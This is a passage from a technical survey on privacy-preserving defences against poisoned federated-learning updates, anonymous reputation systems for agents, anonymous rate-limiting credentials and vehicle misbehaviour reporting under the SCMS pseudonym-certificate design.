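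The check in step 6 works because multiplying the commitments to several shares gives a commitment to their sum. If a server leaves out an accepted share, its total no longer matches that commitment. Each site can also confirm that its own commitment is on the published list. But the check doesn't show that the accept bits are correct. A server that cheats during the test could get an honest site rejected and still pass the audit, and PVBRF-ID assumes that the servers follow the protocol.

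Aljumaily and colleagues implemented the shares, the arithmetic of the tests and the commitments, but not the secure comparison or the proofs that each parameter is within range. Their program simulates these steps and the trusted dealer. The experiments therefore show how well the filter works, but they do not demonstrate a complete secure system.

### Attacks that fail and attacks that pass

The experiments used 222,947 records from a public dataset of industrial traffic, divided among ten simulated sites. The records covered normal traffic and 14 types of attack, in a different mix at each site. The model had 2,319 parameters and trained for 30 rounds. All results are averages over ten runs. The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 of all 15 classes so that rare attacks count as much as common ones. Sites that trained alone reached 0.536, compared with 0.706 for plain federated averaging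 and 0.716 for a model trained on all the data in one place.

Two of the ten sites were malicious in most tests, and three were in the hardest. In the sign-flip attack, the malicious sites reversed the sign of their updates and multiplied them by four. The adaptive attackers knew the limits and submitted updates that did as much damage as possible while barely staying within them.

| Macro-F1 | No attack | Sign-flip | Adaptive, 2 of 10 | Adaptive, 3 of 10 |
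|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.393 | 0.046 |
| Trimmed mean, visible updates | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.597 |
| Multi-Krum, visible updates | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.683 | 0.693 |
| Hidden length test only | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.398 | 0.039 |
| PVBRF-ID | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.645 | 0.571 |
| PVBRF-ID with clipping | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.665 | 0.641 |

The length test stops the oversized sign-flip updates but does nothing against adaptive attackers. The direction test limits the damage adaptive attackers can do, although it never rejects their updates. Three attackers among ten accepted sites can shift the average by at most 3 × 3.5 / 10 = 1.05 times the length of the reference. Clipping, which shortens every accepted update to at most the length of the reference, reduces this limit to 0.3 times. PVBRF-ID can therefore keep the detector usable without identifying the attackers.

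Multi-Krum does better than PVBRF-ID against three adaptive attackers, but the comparison favours Multi-Krum because the attack was designed to exploit PVBRF-ID's limits. PVBRF-ID catches cruder attackers more easily. It rejected 90% of updates from sites that had shifted every label by one, and 87% from sites that had labelled all attacks as normal traffic. However, these two attacks did little harm, lowering the plain average's score by only 0.033 and 0.017 respectively.

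The reference has to come from data that attackers can't influence. When Aljumaily and colleagues used the previous round's average instead of the root set, two adaptive attackers steered the average towards their own updates. The filter then rejected 85% of honest updates, and the score fell to 0.012.

Malicious sites can plant a backdoor by teaching the detector to treat any attack that carries a secret marker as normal traffic. Under PVBRF-ID, the marker worked on nearly 100% of attacks because the poisoned updates were small and pointed in almost the same direction as honest ones. Trimmed mean, which has access to the updates, reduced this to 5%. Adding clipping, noise and a limit on each parameter of the average to PVBRF-ID reduced it to 15%, but lowered the clean score to 0.680. The noise gave an ε of about 41, and Aljumaily and colleagues don't claim that it provides meaningful differential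 privacy.

### What the servers can still learn

Aljumaily and colleagues also measured how much a site's updates reveal about its traffic. They simulated an observer that looks at the 15 parameters setting the model's starting preference for each class. A site with many password attacks, for example, tends to raise the preference for that class. The observer ranked the classes by these changes, and the researchers compared the ranking with the site's actual traffic.

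| What the observer sees | Rank correlation with the site's traffic mix | Most over-represented class among its top three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain updates | 0.81 | 70% |
| One PVBRF-ID server's shares | 0.00 | 20% |
| Both servers' shares | 0.81 | 70% |
| Chance | 0 | 20% |

The 0.00 confirms that the program splits updates correctly, but it isn't independent evidence of privacy, since a single random share contains no information about the update by design. The protection holds only if the servers don't collude. It also doesn't cover what someone could infer from the trained model, or from the published averages and accept bits combined over many rounds.

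An accept bit reveals whether an update fell within the limits, and a long series of them can reveal which sites have unusual traffic. When the maximum length was only 1.5 times the reference, sites with typical traffic passed in about 25 of 30 rounds, while those with the most unusual traffic passed in about ten. Since the bits are public, a competitor could identify the unusual sites by counting rejections. At the recommended limit of 3.5 times the reference, nearly all honest updates passed, and the experiments found no clear link between acceptance and unusual traffic (correlation −0.04, margin of error 0.25).

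Attackers can also use the bits to see whether their last poisoned update passed and adjust the next one. A dishonest server could choose references that point towards one type of attack, then see which sites pass. The audit doesn't show where the reference came from. Aljumaily and colleagues note that an earlier system, FLOD, reveals only the weighted total, but its sites can't check that the servers included their updates.

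Some other hidden tests reveal more than one bit. In the two-server design in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), one server learns each update's exact length and its cosine with the reference. In *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), participants first scale their updates to a standard length, so an honest participant's length reveals little. The coordinator then reconstructs only the length, to exclude anyone who scaled an update wrongly.

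### Blame from overlapping sums

A single server can look for dishonest participants if it gets several sums instead of one. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea from *group testing*, which finds infected people by testing mixed samples. The server places each participant in one or more groups and uses secure aggregation to get each group's sum. It tests the sums for signs of poisoning, then works out which participants, if dishonest, would explain the results.

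Suppose E is the only liar among six participants. The server could form two groups of three, ABC and DEF, and three pairs, AD, BE and CF. Only DEF and BE test positive, and E is the only participant in both. Larger groups hide more but make it harder to identify the liar:

| Groups | Fewest updates in any sum the server can work out | Suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant alone | 1 | E |
| ABC, DEF, AD, BE, CF | 2 | E |
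| ABC, DEF | 3 | D, E, F |
| ABCDEF | 6 | All six |

The number in the middle column can be smaller than the smallest group, because the server can add and subtract the groups' sums. If the groups were the pairs AB, AC and BC, it could work out every individual update, just as an assessor can recover individual ratings from overlapping totals. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore measure privacy by the fewest updates that remain in any combination of sums.

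More liars make the results ambiguous. If A and E both lie in the five-group design, every group except CF tests positive. This clears C and F, but the results would be the same if B and D were the liars instead. With enough liars, every group tests positive and the results don't help identify who is responsible.

In the main experiments, 15 participants formed eight groups of four, which gave the same privacy as a sum of four updates. The server checked each group's model on 100 images of its own and treated the best-performing cluster of groups as clean. It did this in only one training round, which required about twice as much communication as ordinary secure aggregation with all 15 participants.

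In one test, five of the 15 participants labelled pictures of horses as deer. Xhemrishi and colleagues compared two ways of choosing whom to exclude with a robust average called the geometric median:

| Defence | Horses the model labelled as deer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 78.1% |
| Geometric median | 25.2% | 79.7% |
| FedGT, excluding the estimated number of liars | 18.6% | 79.5% |
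| FedGT, excluding everyone above a suspicion threshold | 5.3% | 76.5% |
| Excluding exactly the five liars | 3.7% | 80.5% |

The threshold version nearly eliminated the attack but also lowered overall accuracy, probably because it excluded honest participants too. Against five participants who mislabelled every class, both versions were less accurate than the geometric median, at 71.7% and 76.8% compared with 78.5%. FedGT has the advantage over PVBRF-ID of needing only one server, but that server sees sums of four updates, which hide each participant less well than the sum of all 15.

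### Sorting encrypted updates

With homomorphic encryption, a server can run a defence such as Krum without groups or a reference. However, Krum has to sort distances, and sorting encrypted numbers is very slow. *Lancelot* (2024), by Jiang, Yang and colleagues, avoids this by using a separate key centre that holds the decryption key. The server calculates the distances between encrypted updates and sends them, still encrypted, to the key centre, which decrypts and sorts them. The key centre then returns an encrypted list of ones and zeros that marks which updates to keep. In the example with A, B and C, this list would be (1, 1, 0). The server would multiply each update by its entry and add up the results, which gives it an encryption of (7, 3) without revealing that C was rejected.

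Jiang and colleagues claim "zero information leakage", but their key centre sees the distances. The full set of distances reveals how the updates are positioned relative to one another, such as two close together and one far away, but not the updates themselves. If the key centre and the server colluded, they could decrypt everything. Kasyap and colleagues instead divide the key among several servers, which must all cooperate to decrypt anything. Their method multiplies the hidden values by a secret random number before decrypting the results needed for sorting. This preserves the order. If the same number multiplies every distance, it also preserves their ratios, so the servers could still see that one update is much further away than the others.

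Encryption also greatly increases computing time. With ten participants and a model of 21 million parameters, one training pass with Krum took 30 seconds without encryption, nine minutes with Lancelot and over three hours with a standard encryption library. With 100 participants and a rule based on the median, a pass took 81 seconds without encryption and 12.4 hours with Lancelot. With ten participants and a model of about 62,000 parameters, it took 1.2 seconds without encryption and 3.7 seconds with Lancelot.

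PVBRF-ID's main overhead is communication. With ten sites, it exchanges 1.72 MiB per round, about 19 times as much as plain averaging, and Aljumaily and colleagues estimate that clipping would raise this to about 27 times. Checking the commitments took roughly eight seconds per round, which the researchers call an upper bound because the program is plain Python. However, the program also used keys too short to be secure, and longer keys would slow it down. The model was tiny compared with Lancelot's, and the proof that PVBRF-ID's hidden arithmetic cannot overflow covers only models with fewer than 524,288 parameters.

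*FL-LTD*, presented in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026), needs much less computation than methods that inspect participants' updates. It looks instead for sudden jumps in the training error that each participant reports. In a test with five participants, it raised accuracy under attack from 41% to 84%. But the attacker in that test was detectable because it reported erratic errors, and a more careful attacker could report errors that looked normal.

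### Honest sites with unusual data

All these filters treat being different as a warning sign. A remote pumping station that has suffered a rare attack may submit an unusual update for that very reason, and its evidence may be especially useful to the other sites. PVBRF-ID's experiments show how much the risk of rejection depends on the filter's settings. The table covers runs without attackers, so every rejection is a false alarm:

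| Filter | Honest updates rejected | Accepted from the most typical third of sites | Accepted from the least typical third |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVBRF-ID, limit 1.5 times the reference | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% |
| PVBRF-ID, limit 2.5 times | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| PVBRF-ID, limit 3.5 times | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 30.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% |

Multi-Krum always rejects three updates out of ten in this set-up, even if all ten are honest, and the rejected ones come mostly from unusual sites. PVBRF-ID avoids this with a generous limit, which also lets attackers do more without being rejected. The direction test has a similar trade-off. Raising its minimum cosine from −0.3 to 0 improved the score against three adaptive attackers from 0.571 to 0.640, but increased false alarms from 0.9% to 16.5%. Towards the end of training, the test flagged about a third of honest updates.

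Xhemrishi and colleagues found the same problem in photographs of skin lesions, which they divided among 15 participants partly by camera type. Two participants had very unusual data, and FedGT sometimes excluded honest participants of this kind. With five attackers who labelled melanomas as harmless moles, the threshold version reduced the share of melanomas that the model mistook for moles from 38.7% to 17.7%. But average accuracy across all types of lesion fell from 60.3% with no defence to 54.9%. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute the loss to false alarms.

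Averaging each update with its nearest neighbours before looking for outliers can protect honest but unusual contributors, because it brings honest updates closer together. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) does this with secret shares. It requires more than two thirds of participants to be honest, and the coordinator learns the distances between updates, as Lancelot's key centre does.

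PVBRF-ID's false-alarm rate of 0.9% may be optimistic, because Aljumaily and colleagues chose the limits using one of the ten runs they report, on the same dataset. The root set also contained examples of all 15 classes, so the experiments don't show how the filter would treat an honest site that was the first to see a new kind of attack.

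## Reputation for agents without a fixed identity

A contractor that uses a new name for every client prevents anyone from linking its jobs, but it also loses its record, because each client sees a newcomer with a Beta score of 0.5. To keep both its record and its privacy, it must collect ratings under one name and show them under the next without revealing that both names belong to the same contractor. The secret sums of ratings don't make this possible, because the assessor has to tell the witnesses which agent it is asking about.

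### Five ways to carry a record

Gurtler and Goldberg check their 42 systems for four privacy properties: hiding who gave a rating, whether two ratings share a witness, whether two uses of a reputation share a subject, and the exact score. They sort the systems into five families:

| Family | Systems | How a subject gets its reputation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 3 | Witnesses give it points, which it deposits with a bank | Negative ratings |
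| Signatures | 2 | It collects signed votes and proves how many witnesses signed | Negative ratings |
| Transfer | 9 | A third party moves its score from an old pseudonym to a new one | Heavy reliance on the third party |
| Secret sums | 9 | Witnesses calculate a total when an assessor asks | The subject needs a lasting name |
| Tickets | 19 | Each dealing gives a witness the right to submit one rating | Most need a third party, and those on public ledgers don't hide the subject's name |

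The coin system by Androulaki and colleagues lets a rating move between names. A contractor receives a coin under a temporary pseudonym and exchanges it at the bank for a *blind signature*, which the bank gives without seeing what it signs. The contractor then removes the blinding and deposits the result under its permanent identity. The bank recognises its own signature but can't tell which exchange it came from.

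### One round of AnonRep

AnonRep, one of the ticket systems, provides all four properties. Zhai, Wolinsky and colleagues (2016) designed it for message boards whose members rate each other's posts. Several independently run servers keep a list of every member's permanent public key and score. Each score has one layer of encryption per server, so no server can read it alone. Members stay anonymous as long as at least one server is honest, and they don't need to know which one.

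A round has six steps:

1. The first server transforms every public key with a secret number that it uses only in this round. It removes its layer of encryption from every score, shuffles the list and passes it on with a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the rules.
2. The other servers do the same in turn. The final list contains a one-time pseudonym and a readable score for each member, but no server knows the whole shuffle.
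3. Each member finds its own pseudonym and signs a post with it. The servers publish the post with the member's score.
4. Members rate posts with +1 or −1. Their signatures prove that they belong to the group but not who they are.
5. The servers add up the votes. A member with a score of 4 who receives three positive votes and two negative ones now has 5.
6. The servers encrypt the scores again and reverse the shuffle, which returns each new score to the right permanent key.

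Members can find their pseudonyms because the servers apply the same secrets to a shared base number as to the public keys. Suppose the base is 2, a member's private key is 3 and all calculations are modulo 23. The public key is 2³ = 8. The first server's secret is 4, so it changes the base to 2⁴ = 16 and the key to 8⁴, which reduces to 2. The second server's secret is 5, which turns 16 into 6 and 2 into 9. The member calculates 6³ = 216, which also reduces to 9, and so recognises its pseudonym. Real keys are so long that nobody can do this without the private key.

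The votes use *linkable ring signatures*. Each vote contains a tag that depends on the post and the witness's private key, so if a witness votes twice on the same post, both votes have the same tag and the servers ignore the second. A witness's votes on different posts have unrelated tags. But any member can vote on any post, so a version for contractors would also need proof that the witness had been a client.

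### What a round costs and still reveals

With 10,000 members, each server needed about a minute of computing per round, and a member needed less than ten seconds to prepare a vote. With 100,000 members, a shuffle took each server about 15 minutes. Splitting the members into 20 groups of 5,000 reduced this to 50 seconds, but made each member anonymous only within their own group. Zhai and colleagues suggest 24-hour rounds for a site like Stack Overflow, where the initial shuffle by five servers would take less than 1% of each round.

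Votes can require more computation than the shuffle because each signature covers the whole group. Checking a signature takes about as long as making one, so 10,000 votes could require up to 28 hours of processor time, although the test servers had 36 cores to share the work. If every member votes once, the total processor time grows with the square of the group's size. The tests also used 512-bit numbers, which are too short to be secure today, and longer ones would be slower.

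Two posts by the same member in one round carry the same pseudonym, so Zhai and colleagues advise members to post only once per round. An observer may also be able to narrow down who wrote a set of posts by checking who was online. If a random tenth of the 10,000 members is online in each round, and the observer can tell from the content that posts in different rounds share an author, about 1,000 candidates remain after one round, 100 after two and ten after three. Members can reduce this risk by posting only when a fixed group of others is also online.

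Formal definitions of anonymity can have gaps too. In *Anonymous Reputation Systems with Revocation, Revisited*, Katsumata, Nishimaki and colleagues show that all previous definitions for one class of anonymous review system allowed users' purchase histories to leak.

### Showing that a score is high enough

In basic AnonRep, a member who scores 1,000 when everyone else scores below 10 is recognisable in every round. Some transfer systems avoid this by rounding scores until several members share each value, or by making members wait until enough of them want a new pseudonym.

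AnonRep's stronger version keeps the scores encrypted throughout. A member chooses a "reputation budget" and proves in zero knowledge that its score is at least that high. For example, a member with a score of 5 could post with a budget of 2. The servers still update the score by adding encrypted votes. Zhai and colleagues' prototype supports such proofs only in limited form. *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (Goodrich and Kerschbaum, 2011) also proposes zero-knowledge comparisons, to protect privacy from the service that adds up the ratings.

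The same approach could work for a Beta score, even though its formula contains a division. A score of at least 0.8 means that

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2) ≥ 0.8, or good − 4 × bad ≥ 3.

The contractor with seven good reports and one bad report just passes, since 7 − 4 = 3. If its two counts were encrypted homomorphically, anyone could calculate an encryption of 3 from them, and the contractor would only have to prove that the hidden number was at least 3.

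A contractor that always proves a score of at least 937 is easy to recognise by that threshold, so a few standard thresholds would be safer. Even then, if only 40 of 10,000 agents pass the highest one, anyone who uses it is known to be one of those 40. A pass also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind the score, because three good reports and no bad ones are enough to pass. An assessor who cares about this would need a second proof, for example that the contractor has at least 50 reports.

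### Ratings that the subject would rather lose

A contractor that keeps its own ratings can discard the bad ones and still give a valid proof about the rest. *Signatures of Reputation*, by Bethencourt, Shi and Song, avoids this problem by supporting only monotonic scores, which can't fall. Members collect signed votes and prove how many different people voted for them. A contractor that satisfied ten clients and defrauded 90 therefore looks the same as one that satisfied ten and had no others.

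AnonRep can include negative votes because the servers hold the scores and subjects never handle their own ratings. Gurtler and Goldberg describe other solutions that leave the subject a larger role:

- In ARTSense, a system for people who collect sensor data, the server rates each contribution in a sealed ticket. The contributor must redeem the ticket without knowing whether the rating is good or bad. This works less well for contributors who already know that they sent poor data, since they can guess the rating.
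- In the system by Bazin and colleagues, the subject signs a ticket before it knows the rating, and the witness later sends it the rating anonymously. The subject periodically submits its ratings to several auditors. If one is missing, the witness can prove to the auditors that it was valid. One honest auditor is enough, but witnesses have to check that their ratings appear.
- In Voss's coin system, the subject puts up reputation coins before the job. A dissatisfied client can cancel some or all of them, so the subject can't avoid the penalty by refusing a rating. This also gives the client a means of extortion.

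*Street Rep* (2025) proposes a way to use scores across services without making the accounts linkable. Unless such a scheme requires every account to be included, an agent can hide bad ratings by leaving out the service where it behaved badly.

### Reputation without a global observer

Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, argues that unlinkability conflicts only with reputation that depends on a global observer, such as a registry or ledger that tracks all interactions. The ERC-8004 registries are an example. Dangol regards two alternatives as compatible with privacy. An agent can carry signed attestations, for example that it completed a certain number of tasks at a certain quality, and show them without revealing its clients. Two agents can also build trust through repeated dealings with each other.

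AnonRep supports part of this argument because it produces a community-wide score without any server seeing who rated whom. Anonymity therefore conflicts with having a party that sees everything, not with having a shared score. The argument shows that a record can follow an anonymous agent, but not that the record will be honest.

Suppose ten identities belong to one party and vote for each other in every AnonRep round. Each gains nine points per round, or 270 after 30 rounds. An open record would let investigators notice the same ten accounts praising each other in every round. AnonRep changes the pseudonyms each round and hides who cast each vote, so the servers see only some posts with nine positive votes. Zhai and colleagues put Sybil attacks outside the scope of their design.

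In Bethencourt and colleagues' system, each identity would gain nine points in total, because a witness's repeated votes for the same subject count once. But this rule gives a client no way to add weight after 30 good jobs or to record a later disappointment. The system also relies on a certificate authority to let each user join under only one permanent key.

Portable attestations have the same weakness as other ratings if the contractor's business partners can issue them. Xiong and colleagues found suspected Sybils on public blockchains by tracing where reviewers' money came from, but selective disclosure is meant to hide such connections, so the assessor would have to rely on whoever checks the issuers' identities. The assessor would also need a complete count of the contractor's jobs, since otherwise the contractor could show only its successes.

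Pairwise records avoid these problems because no third party can invent evidence. The contractor needs only a separate lasting pseudonym for each client. But such records don't help an assessor that has never dealt with the contractor.

Another defence is to make each rating cost something. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) concludes that this can reduce bad-mouthing and ballot stuffing but not eliminate them. Hasan and colleagues note that most current privacy-preserving systems lack defences against some common attacks. Hiding witnesses' identities can still be worthwhile, even though it makes attacks harder to detect. Gurtler and Goldberg (2022) designed PRSONA for online communities, where people who act against an abusive member can be in danger if their identities are revealed.

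### What the traffic reveals

Anonymous credentials don't hide the messages between agents. Dangol tested what those messages reveal in A2A, a protocol agents use to assign each other tasks. Dangol ran official sample agents through 270 workflows of nine types and recorded only the endpoints, times, sizes and directions of messages. A classifier using these records identified the type of workflow in 67% of cases, compared with 11% by chance. Given only the first 30% of a workflow, it was right 37% of the time.

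The classifier recognised recurring routines but did not infer the purpose of new ones. Its accuracy fell to 18% on combinations of agents missing from its training data. Its ability to recognise routines is still a problem for a firm that runs the same process every week, because a competitor might recognise the process and act before it finishes.

Giving agents a new identifier for each workflow made almost no difference in this test, because all traffic passed through one coordinating agent and the endpoints revealed little. Making messages uniform in size and sending them at regular intervals reduced accuracy to 4.2 times chance. Doing both reduced it to chance.

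A stronger adversary could partly overcome these defences. In a separate test with live web connections, Dangol trained the classifier on protected traffic, and it reached 37% accuracy, compared with 17% by chance. Only a constant stream of real and dummy messages, combined with fresh identifiers, reduced accuracy to chance, and this used 16 times as much data. Protection also depends on wide adoption. In a simulation where half of the service providers used the defences that use less data, accuracy was still 91%.

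A few companies could watch much of this traffic if they cooperated. Dangol found 1,424 public endpoints for MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools. Of these, 42% were behind Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together handled 75%.

### Limiting use without naming the user

Websites often limit abuse by counting requests per account or network address, which fails when an agent changes both. A2A's authentication options also depend on a lasting identity. Dangol suggests replacing these options with tokens in the style of Privacy Pass, a system of anonymous web tokens standardised by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The tokens prove what an agent is allowed to do without revealing who it is. Dangol leaves this part of the design unfinished.

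Cloudflare proposed rate-limited anonymous credentials for AI agents in 2025, based on drafts under discussion in the IETF's Privacy Pass group. Suppose a credential allows 100 requests per day at each site. For every request, the agent calculates a tag from the credential's secret, the site, the date and a counter, and proves that the counter is between 1 and 100. The site can't link the tags to one another, but reusing a counter produces the same tag again, as with duplicate votes in AnonRep. The agent therefore can't make a 101st request to that site in a day without repeating a tag.

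Another draft works like a prepaid balance. The agent spends credits at a site and receives a new credential for the remainder, which the site can't link to the old one. The site can return some of the credits after a normal visit and keep them after an abusive one. The site can therefore punish an agent during the visit without needing to recognise that agent later.

A site can also reduce the limit or stop accepting credentials from a careless issuer, but if the issuer serves 10,000 agents, this punishes all of them for what one did. The site can't ban one agent or compare today's suspicious request with yesterday's. An attacker with credentials from 50 accounts can make 5,000 requests a day instead of 100, and a request limit does little against an attack that needs only one request.

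### When a new name pays for itself

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that must decide in each period whether to work honestly or take its clients' money and start again. Its business volume v depends on its score and on the amount of evidence behind the score. In simplified notation, its immediate profits are

cheating: (t − d) × v − r

honest work: (f − a × d) × v − c

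where t is the share of the volume it can steal, d the deposit it would lose as a share of volume, and r the cost of restarting. Its fee is f, the cost of tying up each dollar of deposit is a, and the cost of doing the work well is c. To each profit, the model adds the discounted value of the business that the agent can expect afterwards.

Suppose a contractor handles $1,000 a month, could steal 60% of it and charges a 10% fee. Honest work costs $40 a month, restarting under a new identity costs $50, and there is no deposit. Each theft then nets $550 after the restart cost, while honest work nets $60 a month. For simplicity, a new identity earns nothing for some months and then regains the full volume. Ignoring discounting, repeated cheating earns more than honest work if the months without income number eight or fewer, because $550 every nine months is about $61 a month.

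A good reputation gives an agent more future income to lose by cheating, but it also attracts more money that the agent can steal today. Gatta and colleagues derive conditions under which the second effect is stronger, so that the temptation to cheat increases with reputation.

Cheating can be even more attractive if the agent keeps its old identity. If a score moves one-tenth of the way towards each new rating, a rating of 0 reduces a score of 0.9 only to 0.81, and the agent keeps its long record. Gatta and colleagues show that, for any given value of future business, an established agent has more reason to cheat in this case than if it had to start from nothing. AnonRep's fixed votes have a similar effect, because one defrauded client can reduce a contractor's score only from 50 to 49, however much money the client lost.

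### Deposits and one credential per owner

A deposit reduces the profit from cheating immediately. Gatta and colleagues calculate the deposit at which cheating stops being more profitable in the current period, for an agent with the highest possible volume:

d = (t − f − r / v) / (1 − a)

If tying up a dollar costs two cents a month, the contractor in the example would need a deposit of 46% of its volume, or $459. The formula leaves out the $40 cost of honest work, and including it raises the deposit to $500. A smaller deposit may be enough if reputation takes a long time to rebuild. With a $200 deposit, cheating brings in $350 and honest work brings in $56 a month, so repeated cheating pays only if the new identity rebuilds its reputation within five months.

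These calculations assume that a cheating agent always loses its deposit. If a client can prove misconduct only half the time, the deposit has to be roughly twice as large. Someone has to judge the evidence, which may mean showing them the files the client wanted to protect. Deposits also make honest work less profitable and exclude newcomers who can't afford them.

Issuing one credential per person prevents whitewashing as long as nobody can obtain a second. The issuer has to check applicants' identities, but blind signatures can stop it from learning which pseudonyms they use later. Even permanent exclusion doesn't deter an agent that plans to leave soon. In the example without a deposit, $550 equals about nine months of honest profit, so a contractor that expects to close within that time still gains by cheating.

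Limiting each AI agent to one credential would achieve little, because its owner can easily create another agent. The credential would have to belong to the owner. A company with 1,000 agents could then divide its request limit among them, but if they also shared a reputation, one agent's misconduct would damage the record of the other 999. Separate records would avoid this, but the owner could then escape a bad record by replacing the agent.

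## Vehicles that report each other under changing pseudonyms

A connected car has one long-term credential and thousands of disposable pseudonym certificates. Up to ten times a second, it broadcasts its position, speed and recent path so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a possible collision. It signs these messages with the pseudonym certificates, which show that an authority has admitted the car but not which car it is. It keeps changing certificates so that nobody can track it. Each car assesses the messages it receives and can act as a witness by reporting a suspicious sender.

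Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018) describe the SCMS, a US design for issuing and revoking these certificates, in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*. V2X, or vehicle-to-everything, covers messages that cars send to each other and to roadside equipment. They expected the messages to trigger warnings, not to steer or brake the car, and thought the main risk was that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings.

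### Twenty names a week

An early version gave each certificate its own five-minute slot, so each car needed 105,120 a year. A car that seldom goes online might need three years' supply, and over 95% would go unused because the average American commutes for less than an hour a day. The SCMS instead gives each car at least 20 certificates, all valid for the same week. The car can switch between them about every five minutes, and if it reuses one, an observer can link its messages only within that week. For 300 million vehicles, this still comes to about 300 billion certificates a year.

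The drawback is that a hacked car has 20 valid pseudonyms at once and can pose as 20 cars, which is a Sybil attack with genuine credentials. *SECMACE* (2017) describes how such an attacker could send several false hazard warnings that seem to come from different vehicles. The general remedy it cites is to issue certificates whose lifetimes don't overlap and have secure hardware in the car enforce this. If the car has to store its certificates in advance, this brings back the problem of unused certificates.

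### What each authority knows

The SCMS divides the work among organisations so that none of them can track a car alone:

| Organisation | What it knows | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | The car's enrolment certificate, a long-term passport | The contents of the weekly certificates |
| Certificate authority | Every weekly certificate it creates | Which car receives it, and which certificates belong together |
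| Two linkage authorities | Half each of the data that link a car's certificates | The other half |
| Misbehaviour authority | The certificates that appear in reports | Whether two of them belong to one car, unless the others help |

A car gets its certificates in four steps:

1. It sends the registration authority one public key and a rule for deriving more. A proxy hides its network address.
2. The registration authority derives a new key for each certificate and shuffles requests from many cars before passing them on. The prototype shuffled 10,000 requests at a time, or a day's worth if that came first.
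3. The certificate authority alters each key again with a secret random number, creates the certificate and encrypts it so that only the car can read it.
4. The registration authority bundles the encrypted certificates by week, and the car downloads them.

The keys work like AnonRep's pseudonyms. Suppose the base is 2, public keys are calculated modulo 23, and the car's private key is 3, so its public key is 2³ = 8. The registration authority's rule adds 4 to the private key, which multiplies the public key by 2⁴ and gives 13. The certificate authority adds 2, which multiplies the public key by 2² and gives 6. The car learns both additions and calculates its new private key, 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The registration authority has seen 13 but not 6, so it can't recognise the certificate on the road. The SCMS does the equivalent calculations with elliptic curves.

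### One pair of seeds to revoke a car

Each certificate also contains a *linkage value*, a 9-byte number that looks random. Each of the two linkage authorities starts with its own random secret seed for each car and hashes it every week to get the next week's seed. Anyone who has this week's seed can calculate next week's, but not last week's. Each linkage authority derives one number per certificate from its weekly seed. The certificate authority then combines the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give the linkage value 1101. Neither linkage authority can calculate the linkage value without the other.

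When the misbehaviour authority decides to revoke a car, the organisations proceed as follows:

1. The misbehaviour authority sends the linkage value from the offending certificate to the certificate authority, which returns a hash of the original request.
2. The registration authority uses the hash to find the car's enrolment certificate and blocks it. It doesn't disclose that certificate, but returns encrypted pointers to the car's two chains of seeds.
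3. Each linkage authority looks up its chain and returns the seed for the current week.
4. The misbehaviour authority publishes both seeds on a revocation list.
5. Every other car calculates the offender's linkage values for this week and all later ones, and ignores messages that carry them.

A list of 10,000 revoked cars takes about 400 KB, or 40 bytes per car, whereas listing three years of linkage values would take about 28 KB per car. Blocking the enrolment certificate also prevents whitewashing, because the car can return only after somebody sets up its unit from scratch.

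A revoked car loses its privacy because anyone with the revocation list can recognise all its certificates until its unit stops transmitting. Earlier weeks stay protected, but the published seeds link all the certificates from the week of revocation, so if the authority acts on a Friday, those the car used on Monday are linked too. An honest owner whose position sensor has failed can lose privacy in the same way, since the SCMS revokes faulty devices as well as malicious ones.

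### From US pilots to a European standard

An early version of the SCMS ran in a US field trial called the Safety Pilot Model Deployment. In 2018, the later design was due for use in the US Department of Transportation's Connected Vehicle Pilot Program. An IEEE working group then adopted the specifications as a basis for a standard, according to ESCRYPT's *Misbehavior Detection in V2X Communications* (2019).

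Europe has its own credential system, whose policy obliges certificate authorities to monitor and report misbehaviour. But the policy leaves the requirements for the reporting system to a future release, as the European standards body ETSI notes in its January 2026 specification, *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2*. European carmakers therefore have a common format for reports but no binding rules yet on what the reporting system must do.

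### What a report says about its sender

5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from an industry association, limits misbehaviour to incorrect content in messages and reports, which excludes radio jamming, for example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) lists typical cases from VeReMi, a public dataset of labelled messages. A car may repeat one fixed position, shift its true position by a constant distance, invent random positions or speeds, or send correct data late. In an example from Brecht and colleagues, a car claims to be three metres to the left of its true position, which sets off warnings in oncoming traffic.

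An ETSI report contains the time it was generated, the location of the last observation and a section specific to the type of message reported. The reporting car identifies the suspect by whatever identity it knows, normally just a temporary certificate. It can send the report in plain text, signed, or signed and then encrypted. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies a general report format for systems that use SAE's message standards.

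In the SCMS version, a report includes the suspicious messages, their certificates, and the reporter's own certificate and signature. The reporter encrypts the report for the misbehaviour authority, which learns that the holder of a particular certificate was at a particular place and time. A car that reports three others on its way to work gives the authority three times and places along its route. The registration authority shuffles reports from different cars to stop the misbehaviour authority from reconstructing routes. Shuffling helps little if the three reports carry the same certificate, or if their times and places fit a single journey.

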